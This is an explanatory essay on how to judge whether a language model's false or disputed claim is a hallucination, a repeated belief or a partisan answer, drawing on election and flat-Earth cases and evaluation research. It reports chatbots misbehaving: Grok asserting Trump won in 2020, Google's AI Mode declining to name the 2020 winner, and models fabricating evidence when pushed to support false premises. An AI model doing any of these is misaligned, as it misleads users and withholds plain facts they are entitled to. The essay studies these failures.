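# Telling hallucination from contested belief when a language model repeats a false or disputed claim

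## Two cases and three accounts of what goes wrong

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models with a conversational interface. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers and journalists usually call it a hallucination. The word suits many errors, but it fits less well when people hold the same false view. If a model outputs "the Earth is flat", the program may have produced the words by accident, or it may be repeating people who believe them. If it outputs "Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election", a third possible reading is that the answer favors one side of a political dispute, and readers will disagree about which reading is right.

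The flat-Earth case is an illustration, not a recorded incident. Greek scholars estimated the Earth's circumference in the third century BC, and spacecraft have photographed the whole globe. But people who believe the Earth is flat still write a good deal, so the web text that models learn from includes their claims.

The election case is real. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in reply to a user of the social network X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election." Its reasons included unexplained vote spikes and breaches in the custody of mail-in ballots, as Claridge (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won*. Versions of this story had circulated widely before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. Grok's later answers named Biden as the winner and described the earlier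 one as "a brief glitch or anomaly". The earlier answer was untypical of chatbots in general. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies in tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026.

A model can also go wrong on this question without stating anything false. In October 2026 users posted screenshots of Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine. Asked about 2016 and 2024, it named Trump as the winner; asked about 2020, it sent the user to the official results. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, noted that courts have repeatedly rejected Trump's claim of a rigged vote, and that Google blamed a "technology gap", since apparently fixed. One journalist who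 posted the screenshots read the gap as a bid for Republican favour. (The US government's America.gov chatbot went from one behaviour to the other: it named Biden and then stopped answering, as Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported.)

A chatbot might instead make an error that nobody would defend, such as telling a voter that registration closes on 12 October when the state closes it on 5 October. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good measured errors of this kind by putting questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that in an October sample 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter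 into missing a deadline, turning up on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. These figures are interim, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology with a final report in early November.

The deadline may have had a source even though it looks invented, because an outdated answer was once correct and somebody published it. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 3,000 AI-generated guides in which ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot. Many of the errors they found came from inaccurate websites that the chatbots cited, and those sites appeared to be partly AI-written. Whether people dispute a claim is therefore a separate question from where a model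 got it. A model can take a falsehood from a source even if no one defends it, and could in principle produce by chance a falsehood that millions of people defend.

### How a model produces a statement

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of human writing. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word or fragment that actually came next more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and opinions together. Nothing in the procedure labels a sentence as true. The model trains on a line from an astronomy textbook in the same way as a line from a flat-Earth forum, though the lines differ in how often similar ones appear and in the text around them. After the words "flat-Earthers think the Earth is", a good predictor should give "flat"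 the highest probability.

In a further stage of training, people or other models grade sample answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that received better grades. A model whose earlier training text included every side of a dispute can end this stage with one habitual answer to it, which depends partly on the raters' judgment and the company's guidelines.

Many chatbots also search the web and add the documents they find to the model's input before it answers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, accepts that this can improve accuracy but points out that the documents can introduce errors. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's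 AI tools repeated falsehoods that came from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, in the weeks before the 2026 vote.

The company that runs a chatbot can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users often don't see. Two changes to Grok's system prompt show how much these instructions can matter. *Grok AI blocked results on Musk and Trump over misinformation claims* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee altered the prompt without approval, and Grok briefly withheld search results that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. That July, xAI itself rewrote the instructions, which it publishes, and added guidance on claims that Grok should not shy away from making, according to Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Both changes came months before Grok's reply about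 the election, and it is possible that neither caused it.

Finally, a wrong answer can be due to chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives a 97% chance to openings that lead to "Biden won" and 3% to openings that lead elsewhere. Out of a million people who ask, about 30,000 will not get the correct answer. A screenshot of one wrong answer doesn't show whether the model gives that answer rarely or every time.

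Asking the chatbot what happened doesn't help much either. When the magazine *Holyrood* asked Grok why it might spread conspiracy theories, the reply mentioned the volume of opinions on X and users who trick the model into playing a role. Both explanations are plausible, but Grok generated them by the same word-by-word process as the original error, and it has no record of its training to consult.

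### From unfaithful translation to any false statement

In work on language, "hallucination" began as a narrow term. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2019 research on machine translation, where small changes to an input sentence could produce an unrelated translation. Researchers on automatic summarization then extended the term to cover any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if that part is true. Later surveys distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes.

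The older sense of "hallucination" is far from ordinary usage, as a model's summary of a flat-Earth pamphlet shows. If the summary repeats the pamphlet's claim that "the Earth is a disc ringed by ice", it is faithful to the source and so contains no hallucination in the older sense. But if the model adds a correct figure for the Earth's circumference that the pamphlet doesn't mention, that figure counts as a hallucination.

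Chatbots made the older sense hard to apply, because people ask them questions without supplying a source text. Answers were instead checked against the world, or against what the person checking believed about it. By 2024 this broader sense was also common outside computer science. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* defined hallucinations as responses containing "false, misleading, and made-up information presented as factually accurate". That definition covers the registration deadline, the bees and Grok's reply. Liu and colleagues want to make the term more precise with a definition that ties every hallucination to an explicit standard of truth.

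The word "hallucination" also carries an association from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that isn't there, as when a patient hears a voice in an empty room. Applied to a chatbot, the metaphor suggests an error that starts inside the machine and that nobody else shares. This fits a model that invents a Senate race, but it fits poorly when a model repeats the claim that the Earth is flat. A person who repeats a false rumour is not hallucinating, and a model that reproduces the rumour is closer to that person than to the patient.

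Shao keeps the word "hallucination" but separates AI hallucination from human misinformation, arguing that people spread falsehoods out of bias, motivated reasoning or a wish to deceive, while a model has no beliefs or aims about what it says. This works for the bees, since not even the story's author believed it. Grok's reply is harder to place because people with motives created the claim about a stolen election, but a machine without motives repeated it. Shao's scheme allows for degrees of human involvement, with deliberate deception and flawed prompts towards one end and errors that emerge from the system towards the other, but placing a reply on that scale requires knowing how it came about.

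### Accuracy, consensus or the evaluator

A claim is contested if a substantial group of people disputes it, whether or not the evidence leaves room for dispute. Biden's victory is contested in this sense, whatever courts have ruled, because many Republican voters have told pollsters that they doubt it. Whether the shape of the Earth is contested depends on how large a group must be to count as substantial. Consensus means wide agreement within a named group, because astronomers, judges and the American public can each have a consensus, or lack one, on the same question.

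Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence are true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration to consensus instead requires confidence to match the share of a named group that accepts the claim. The two can differ widely. If 30% of a public thought that Trump won in 2020, a model that put the probability of his victory at 30% would match that public exactly, but it would be giving a sizeable chance to something that did not happen.

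On the simplest account, the error is that the statement is false. The Earth is not flat and Trump did not win in 2020, so both statements are wrong in the same way as the false deadline, no matter how many people would defend them. Shao's working definition of misinformation, content that contradicts the best available evidence, is a version of this account. The account is harder to apply to answers that mislead without asserting anything false. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" and left out that several official reviews had upheld Biden's win there. The testers counted the answer as misleading, though it is difficult to find a false sentence in it.

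An account based on calibration to consensus can explain that verdict. The answer expressed far more doubt than election officials have, and on this account that mismatch is the error. Likewise, a model that calls the Earth flat expresses certainty in a claim that almost every astronomer is certain is false. Models may also do better where experts agree. Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were fabricated when the questions concerned science with a broad consensus. That is evidence about where errors are rare, but it doesn't show that an error consists in disagreeing with a consensus. The main difficulty for the account is deciding whose consensus counts. "Trump won" is badly out of line with the views of judges and election officials, but if the relevant group is the whole American public, an unqualified "Biden won" is overconfident too, which few people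 who grade chatbots would accept.

On the remaining account, whether an answer is an error depends on the standard an evaluator applies. "The Earth is flat" fails against an astronomy textbook but passes as a summary of the pamphlet. "Trump won" fails against the certified results but passes with a grader who thinks the certification was fraudulent. Test results do change with the standard. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a study of more than 3,100 questions put to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and choice of sources also counted. If failing on accuracy there means containing a factual error, more than half of the answers failed without one. Different definitions may also partly explain why Gardner's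 figure for voting logistics was 13.9%, while a study covered by Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, classed nearly a third of voting answers as "incomplete or outdated". The two studies also differed in timing and in the chatbots they tested.

This last account has no way to rank the standards. The grader who rejects the certified results also applies a standard consistently. To call that standard worse than the certified count, we have to appeal to evidence about the election, which makes accuracy part of the account again.

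Choosing among the accounts for a particular answer requires facts about that answer, some of which are of little use until others are known. The judge first has to identify the claim and the standard for judging it, because "Trump won" and "I believe Trump won" may call for different checks. The judge then needs to know whether the evidence settles the question, leaves it open, or settles it despite objections from people who deny the result. The next step is to look for the statement's source in the training text or a retrieved document, if it has one, and then test whether the model repeats the claim when the wording changes or produced it only once, through chance in sampling or in a role that a user assigned. If the claim is stable, the judge can score the model's confidence in it against the truth and against the views of a named group. The judges need checking as well, since two careful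 people can label the same answer differently. Only then can anyone say what the model should have answered. For the 2020 election, the options include a flat correction, an account of who disputes the result and why, and the referral to official records that irritated Google's users.

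## Deciding which claim is judged and what it is checked against

A judge needs recounts, court rulings and certified totals to check the claim "the 2020 election was stolen", but opinion polls to check "many voters think the 2020 election was stolen". The second claim can be true even though the first is false. A judge who only looked for the word "stolen" in a chatbot's answers would wrongly mark the second claim as an error along with the first.

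Liu and colleagues write C(y) for the set of separate factual claims that a reader can find in a model's output y. Grok's reply about the election contains at least three such claims, one each about the winner, vote spikes and mail-in ballots. By their definition, the whole output is a hallucination if any claim in the set is false. They let whoever designs the test decide how to extract the claims, but ask that the method preserve how strongly the speaker commits to each one, so that "X is true" and "X is likely true" remain separate claims.

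A sentence such as "the election may have been stolen" shows a limit of this approach. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a claim about probability, which their definition covers only if the claim includes something checkable, such as a figure of 70%. A reply that hedges enough, such as Claude's evasive answer about voter fraud in Georgia, therefore contains no hallucination under this definition, however misleading it is. But even "may" can be plainly wrong. From a speaker who has seen the recounts and the rulings, it wrongly suggests that they leave the matter open.

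### Assertions, roles and borrowed premises

Grok's claim about who won the election belongs in C(y), even though Grok introduced it with "I believe". Taken literally, those words make the sentence a report about Grok's state of mind, which no certified result could refute. But adding "I believe" to an assertion changes little, except perhaps to soften it, because people who assert something already present themselves as believing it. This is the usual explanation for why it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true, as G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942.

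Sincerely saying "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" sounds absurd, but the absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models make this distinction. They built similar sentences from 200 propositions and asked the models whether a speaker called Robin was making sense. In one version, Robin sincerely asserted the sentence. In another, a teacher had asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. The models' acceptance of the sentence was higher in the worksheet version, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary, coherent sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

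Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader has to notice when an answer is not an assertion. The experiment suggests that models can do this, but some may have been repeating what they had learned about a famous philosophical puzzle. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. A model that recognizes the puzzle may still fail to notice when a speaker in an ordinary chat transcript is playing a role.

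Users often ask chatbots to write in character, for example a speech by someone who thinks the election was stolen or a sermon by a flat-Earth preacher. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) go further and describe everything a chatbot outputs as role play. The software places a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the text as that character would. The character can change during the conversation, and users can push the model into a different role without meaning to. On this view, the model has no true voice beneath its roles. But then it is also playing a role when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France, so role play does not by itself excuse naming the wrong winner of an election.

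How the judge should treat a claim made in a role depends on whether the reader knows about the role. A user who asked for the speech can see the request and will not mistake the speech for an answer about who won. The judge should then attribute the claim to the character and check whether the model wrote what the user wanted. If a company sets the role in a system prompt that users can't see, the judge should treat the claim as a plain assertion, because that is how it appears to them. A screenshot can also hide a role by leaving out the request, so the judge needs the whole conversation.

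What a model says in character is also weak evidence of what it would say out of character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that models say the Earth orbits the Sun but assert the opposite when they play Aristotle. In their experiments, a system prompt alone made a model adopt a historical figure's identity in every sampled answer, while the internal signals that separate true from false statements changed little.

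Shanahan and colleagues use the idea of role play to distinguish three ways a chatbot can output a falsehood. It may make something up, it may play an honest character but have learned wrong information in training, or it may play a character who deceives. To tell these apart, they suggest regenerating the answer many times. Made-up answers should vary widely in meaning, while an honest character's mistake should stay much the same. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but will tend to tell different stories to people who know different things.

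A model can also commit itself to a claim that only the user has stated. Suppose someone asks, "How did the Democrats steal the 2020 election?" and the model lists methods. The reply presupposes that the election was stolen, even though it never states this. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a scoring rule for such cases. The grader receives the question, its false premise, the correct information and the reply. The reply scores 1 if it corrects, rejects or reframes the premise, and 0 if it continues as though the premise were true, even without stating it.

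Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often models fail to challenge false premises. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each. The mildest was a neutral question. The others expressed a tentative belief, mentioned supporting evidence as if it existed, asked for an article supporting the claim, or demanded one with citations. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% for the most insistent requests.

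Some of those failures depend on how the judge attributes the claim. A person who requests an article in favor of a claim has asked for advocacy, and the model may only be supplying it. The grader in this study still recorded agreement whenever the text supported the claim. A judge who treated requested advocacy as a role would count fewer errors. But a request for a one-sided article is not a request for invented evidence, and a user who demands citations presumably wants real ones. When Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 of the failures, they found that models had fabricated evidence in around 12%, almost always in response to the requests for articles.

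### Confusing a belief with the fact it concerns

Models sometimes confuse "this person believes X" with "X". In November 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published an experiment on this in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They began with 1,000 sentences from ten subject areas, half true and half altered to be false (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*). They turned these into 13,000 questions and tested 24 models on them. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

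Many models answered as if the user had asked about X. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models 38.6% less likely. The newer models correctly classified about 91% of true and false statements, so poor factual knowledge doesn't explain their results. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction the user believes is in use. The chatbot explains that the idea is a myth, which is correct but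 doesn't answer the question.

If a user who believes the election was stolen asks a model whether they believe this, and the model answers "No, the election was not stolen", the reply is right about the election but wrong about the user's belief. A judge who checks only the claim about the election will mark the reply correct.

The experiment may overstate the confusion, because "Do I believe that X?" is an odd question to ask right after stating the belief, and a person might also take it as an invitation to check X. Adding "really" to the question cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%, but "Do I really believe that?" sounds like doubt in ordinary English too.

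Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the task to ten open-weight models, including several from the newer Qwen 3.5 family, and varied the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap widened to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. In about 43% of the reasoning traces they sampled, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers with such traces were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

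Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to fact-check. For ordinary belief verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, so the models could usually do the task when the prompt made clear what it was. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude.

In the earlier experiment, Suzgun and colleagues found that newer models recognized false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was a third person such as "Mary", but only 62.6% of the time when it was "I". The election statement "Many voters think it was stolen" is a third-person report, so a grading model is less likely to misread it than a first-person one.

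### Writing the standard down

Two judges who agree on what the claim is may still check it against different things. In Liu and colleagues' opening example, a model is given the text "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

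Their definition, which they first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, makes the evaluator state the assumptions behind such a verdict. It has four parts besides the claims C(y):

- **W, the reference world**, is the reference standard in formal dress: the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules that say which combinations are allowed. In a chess test, W would contain the position, the moves so far and the rules of chess.
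- **V, the view**, is the part of W that the model can see when it receives the input x. It may be a whole document, a few search results or nothing.
- **P, the conflict policy**, is the conflict rule, which decides which source prevails when sources disagree.
- **T, the truth function**, takes the input x and a single claim c and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

The output y is a hallucination relative to W and P if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y). A claim labeled "unknown" doesn't count. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film. The model has retrieved a document that explains this but still names a capital and gives a population of two million. If retrieved documents take priority, the claim about the capital is false, because the document rules out a real capital. The claim about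 the population is labeled "unknown".

The label on a sentence about the 2020 election can change in the same way while the words stay fixed:

| Reference standard | Conflict rule | "Trump won in 2020" | "Biden won in 2020" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified results | The certified count prevails over every other source | False | True |
| A pamphlet from the user that declares Trump the winner | The pamphlet prevails over all other knowledge | True | False |
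| A novel in which Trump wins in 2020 | The novel prevails for events in its story | True | False |
| Everything published about the election | Any dispute between sources makes the claim unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The judge can usually tell from the request which row to use. If a voter asks who won, the judge should check the answer against the certified results, whereas a summary of the pamphlet for a student should be checked against the pamphlet itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for fiction, classing "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as a fictional truth, separate from empirical truths such as the boiling point of water. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise distinguishes agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a context that may be invented.

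Sometimes the request doesn't settle which source the answer should be checked against. If a user uploads the pamphlet and asks, "So who won?", one evaluator will want the model to report what the pamphlet says and another will want the certified result. Liu and colleagues admit that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree, and they don't claim that each task has one correct policy. They ask evaluators to state their policy so that others can interpret and compare the labels.

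Treating every disputed claim as unknown would let anyone exempt a claim from fact-checking by objecting to it, even though the rule may seem neutral. Unknown claims don't count as hallucinations, so a model could name either candidate as the winner of a disputed election and never be wrong. The shape of the Earth would also be unknown as long as flat-Earthers kept disputing it in print.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, offer a simpler definition. Each question q has a set F(q) of canonical answers, and any response outside the set is a hallucination. This works well for their example of a model that says Biden's presidency began in 2020. Biden won the election that year but took office in January 2021. For a disputed question, however, whoever compiles F(q) must take a side or admit several answers, and the definition provides no way to record the reason.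 It also has no "unknown" label, so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless F(q) includes it.

### Does the standard make truth relative?

An evaluator can change the label from "false" to "true" by picking another row of the table, because each row is for a different question. That choice doesn't change the count of electoral votes. Against the pamphlet, "Trump won" is labeled "true" because the pamphlet contains that claim, as a Biden voter can confirm by reading it. The label means only that Trump won according to the pamphlet, which is consistent with Biden having won. Liu and colleagues describe the aim of such an evaluation as "referential consistency" with a stated source, not absolute truth.

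This answer works only where people use different standards for different questions. If one grader treats the pamphlet as the record of what happened in 2020 and another uses the certified count, stating W and P shows exactly where they disagree, but only the evidence about the ballots can settle the disagreement.

### Answers that used to be true

A reference standard also needs a date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that finished training before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 and that can't search the web or find out the date. When asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. They compare the model to an honest, well-informed person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the answer is true if W describes the world in early 2022 but false if it describes the world today.

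The model couldn't have known better, which explains the error but doesn't change the label. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model with no documents to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the view V is empty.

An outdated answer about an election can look political. Suppose a model's training text ends in October 2024 and the model has no web search. If a user in 2026 mentions Trump's second term, the model may reply that Trump has not won one. The model has no text about the November vote, but a reader could take the reply for election denial by a chatbot that favors the Democrats. Before attributing a motive or bias, a judge should compare the end of the training data with the date of the event. Liu and colleagues recommend a versioned standard, such as a dated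 snapshot of Wikipedia, which makes that comparison easier. Outdated training data can't explain Grok's reply, because Grok first appeared in 2023 and its training data can't have ended before the 2020 election.

### Correcting a source that is wrong

When a user supplies a document that contains a false claim, a model can misreport the document by correcting the claim. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks for a summary, and the model describes Confucius as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is correct about Confucius but wrong about the essay, so the teacher doesn't learn that the student made a mistake.

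To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other details with plausible but false ones. One method added random noise to a word's numerical representation and picked the word nearest to the result. In the other, a language model proposed a substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The researchers then asked models to summarize the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They counted an output as harmful factuality if it replaced the false detail with the original one.

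On summaries of texts altered by the noise method, GPT-4o did this in just over 5% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about half as often. Larger models generally made more of these corrections, perhaps because they have learned more facts. GPT-4o restored the original detail in 11.81% of cases when the change came in the first quarter of the text, but in only 0.97% when it came in the last quarter. This may be partly because Wikipedia articles tend to put the most important facts first.

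The basic instruction was "Summarize the given text", which doesn't tell the model what to do about errors. Li and colleagues supplied the conflict rule only when they scored the results. When they added an instruction to use only the given text, GPT-4.1's correction rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5%. As with the belief questions, part of what looked like a failure came from an unclear instruction. But a good share of the corrections remained after the instruction stated the rule, and those are harder to attribute to the wording.

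A summary of the election pamphlet can avoid the conflict by attributing the claim. "The pamphlet claims that Trump won, but the certified results show that Biden did" is accurate about both the pamphlet and the election. Li and colleagues put outputs that contain both the false detail and the original in a separate category, "dual presence", which also includes outputs that muddle the two. Counting names can't distinguish a careful attribution from a confused mixture, so a judge has to read the sentence.

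### How benchmarks avoid the problem

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, usually sets the standard in advance. *TruthfulQA* (2021) counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition doesn't qualify. It uses a standard of evidence close to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), most of the 817 questions concern false beliefs or common misconceptions, which models may have learned from human writing. TruthfulQA therefore includes claims that people defend, but their disagreement doesn't affect the scoring.

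Its scoring is also lenient because it counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. For that reason, the benchmark's designers also wanted answers to be informative. Google's AI Mode, which sent users to the official results when they asked about 2020, would have passed if judged only on truthfulness.

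SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, and its successors include only questions with one indisputable answer, so a grader never needs a rule for sources that disagree. "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" qualifies if "indisputable" means that the evidence leaves no room for doubt, but not if it means that nobody disputes the answer. The second meaning would also exclude every other claim that is contested in the sense used here.

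A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model can recall settled facts, but not that it can describe a dispute fairly, distinguish "voters think so" from "it is so", or recognize that a question is still open. Sathyanathan and colleagues have some evidence on open questions, because their collection included a few claims labeled "mixed", for which only a neutral response counted as accurate. With reasoning switched on, the models responded neutrally to these claims between 3.9% and 17.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was still 64% to 79%, because there were too few mixed claims to lower the average much.

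## Deciding whether a claim is settled, open or only denied

After fixing the claim and the standard, a judge still has to choose between the labels "true", "false" and "unknown". The choice depends on whether someone who knows the evidence well could reasonably doubt the answer, not on whether people dispute it. If such doubt is reasonable, the question is open. Otherwise it is settled, and the people who reject the answer are only denying it, however many of them there are.

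### Five kinds of dispute

Evidence settled the shape of the Earth long ago, and anyone with the right instrument can check it again. In the 2018 documentary *Behind the Curve*, a group of flat-Earthers did so with a laser gyroscope. It recorded a drift of 15 degrees an hour, which is what a globe that turns once a day should produce, and the group began looking for another explanation. A model that answers only "The Earth is round" tells the reader everything they need. Adding that the question divides people would make the answer worse, because it would suggest that both sides are equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one, an error called false balance.

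The answer to who won the 2020 US election rests on records and procedures for checking them, because the election can't be rerun. Georgia counted its presidential ballots three times, once by hand. In Arizona, Republican state senators hired a firm to review the largest county's ballots, and its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer than the official result. Courts also heard some of the lawsuits on their merits, though some Trump supporters believe no court ever looked at the evidence because many suits failed on procedural grounds. *Lost, Not Stolen*, a 2022 report by eight prominent conservatives, examined 64 cases and found that 30 had included a hearing on the merits. Trump's side won one of those, over too few ballots to change the result in Pennsylvania.

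Many Americans nevertheless deny the result. In a December 2023 poll by the *Washington Post* and the University of Maryland, 62% of adults said that Biden's win was legitimate, but only 31% of Republicans did. The latest polls cover later elections. *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (Parks, 2026) reports that less than half of Republicans considered the November 2026 midterms "free and fair". *NEW POLL* (Raderstorf and Kaplan, 2026) puts election denial at about one voter in five, based on a survey of 806 voters the month before the midterms. These numbers don't change what the ballots show, so "Biden won" is a complete answer to the question of who won.

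In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the official result and the published evidence pointed to different winners. The National Electoral Council declared that the sitting president, Nicolás Maduro, had won with about 52% of the vote, and the supreme court upheld this. The council did not publish results by polling station, but the opposition did, because its witnesses had collected the tally sheets that the voting machines print when the polls close. These sheets covered more than 80% of the machines and gave the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, about 67% of the vote. A panel of United Nations experts examined a sample of the sheets and found that all of them had the security features of the original documents.

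A judge required to follow the official result whenever sources conflict would have to label "Maduro won" as true. This rule gives the right label for the 2020 US election because American officials published figures that their opponents could check. When officials withhold the figures, the judge has to split the claim. "The council declared Maduro the winner" is true, but "Maduro received the most votes" conflicts with the best evidence available. A model makes an error if it presents the first claim as if it were the second. "González won" has much better support, but it omits that Maduro took office, which a reader may need to know.

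The origin of COVID-19 is an open question among experts. In June 2025, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared requested data. US intelligence agencies have disagreed with one another, and in January 2025 the CIA favoured a leak, with low confidence. A survey of 168 scientists, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, found an average probability of 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research accident. Neither origin has been established, so a model that states either as fact makes an error, even if later evidence confirms it. A model would also be wrong to describe scientists as evenly split, because a question can be open even when experts consider one answer more likely.

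People can also agree on the facts and still give different answers. Suppose a user asks whether the 2020 election was fair. One person may say yes because officials counted the votes honestly, and another may say no because states widened postal voting in the middle of a campaign. A recount would not settle this, because they disagree about what fairness requires. A model that answers only yes or no presents its choice of meaning as a fact. These disputes usually have factual parts, such as whether postal voting led to many fraudulent ballots, and a judge should check those in the ordinary way. Otherwise anyone could protect a false claim about the count by rewording it as a complaint about fairness. The same ambiguity affects the poll on the midterms, because a Republican who wouldn't call them "free and fair" may doubt the count or only dislike the rules.

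### Who disagrees and what they know

Sorting a dispute into one of these kinds takes knowledge that most people who grade chatbots lack. Few of them can read a viral genome, for example. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which of two rival experts to trust: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. A grader can use these to ask who disagrees, what those people know, whether they reached their views independently and whether anyone has answered their objections.

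Someone can know a lot about a dispute without knowing much about its subject. Goldman separates the main questions of a field from secondary ones about the existing arguments and what prominent researchers think of them. A person may have read every affidavit alleging fraud in the 2020 election but not understand how a county reconciles its ballots with its list of voters. That person could explain what the allegations are, but would be poorly placed to judge whether they are true.

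If a judge counts only people who accept the standard answer as experts, the experts will agree by definition. Track records can help avoid this circularity, because outsiders can sometimes check predictions they couldn't have made. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast but can look up at the stated time, and astronomers who treat the Earth as a globe repeatedly get these forecasts right. A judge can also consider the interests of the people behind the evidence. The Arizona review is unusually strong evidence because the politicians who commissioned it had every reason to hope for a different total.

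An objection counts for less once someone has answered it. The vote spikes that Grok's reply about the election cited as unexplained have an explanation. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not let officials process postal ballots before election day, and large cities then reported big batches at once, mostly for Biden. A critic who shows that a particular batch doesn't fit this explanation gives the judge something new to consider, but repeating the original objection does not, however many people do it. Laypeople often can't tell a good rebuttal from a fluent one, though. Goldman accepts that a quick and confident debater may look like the better expert without being one.

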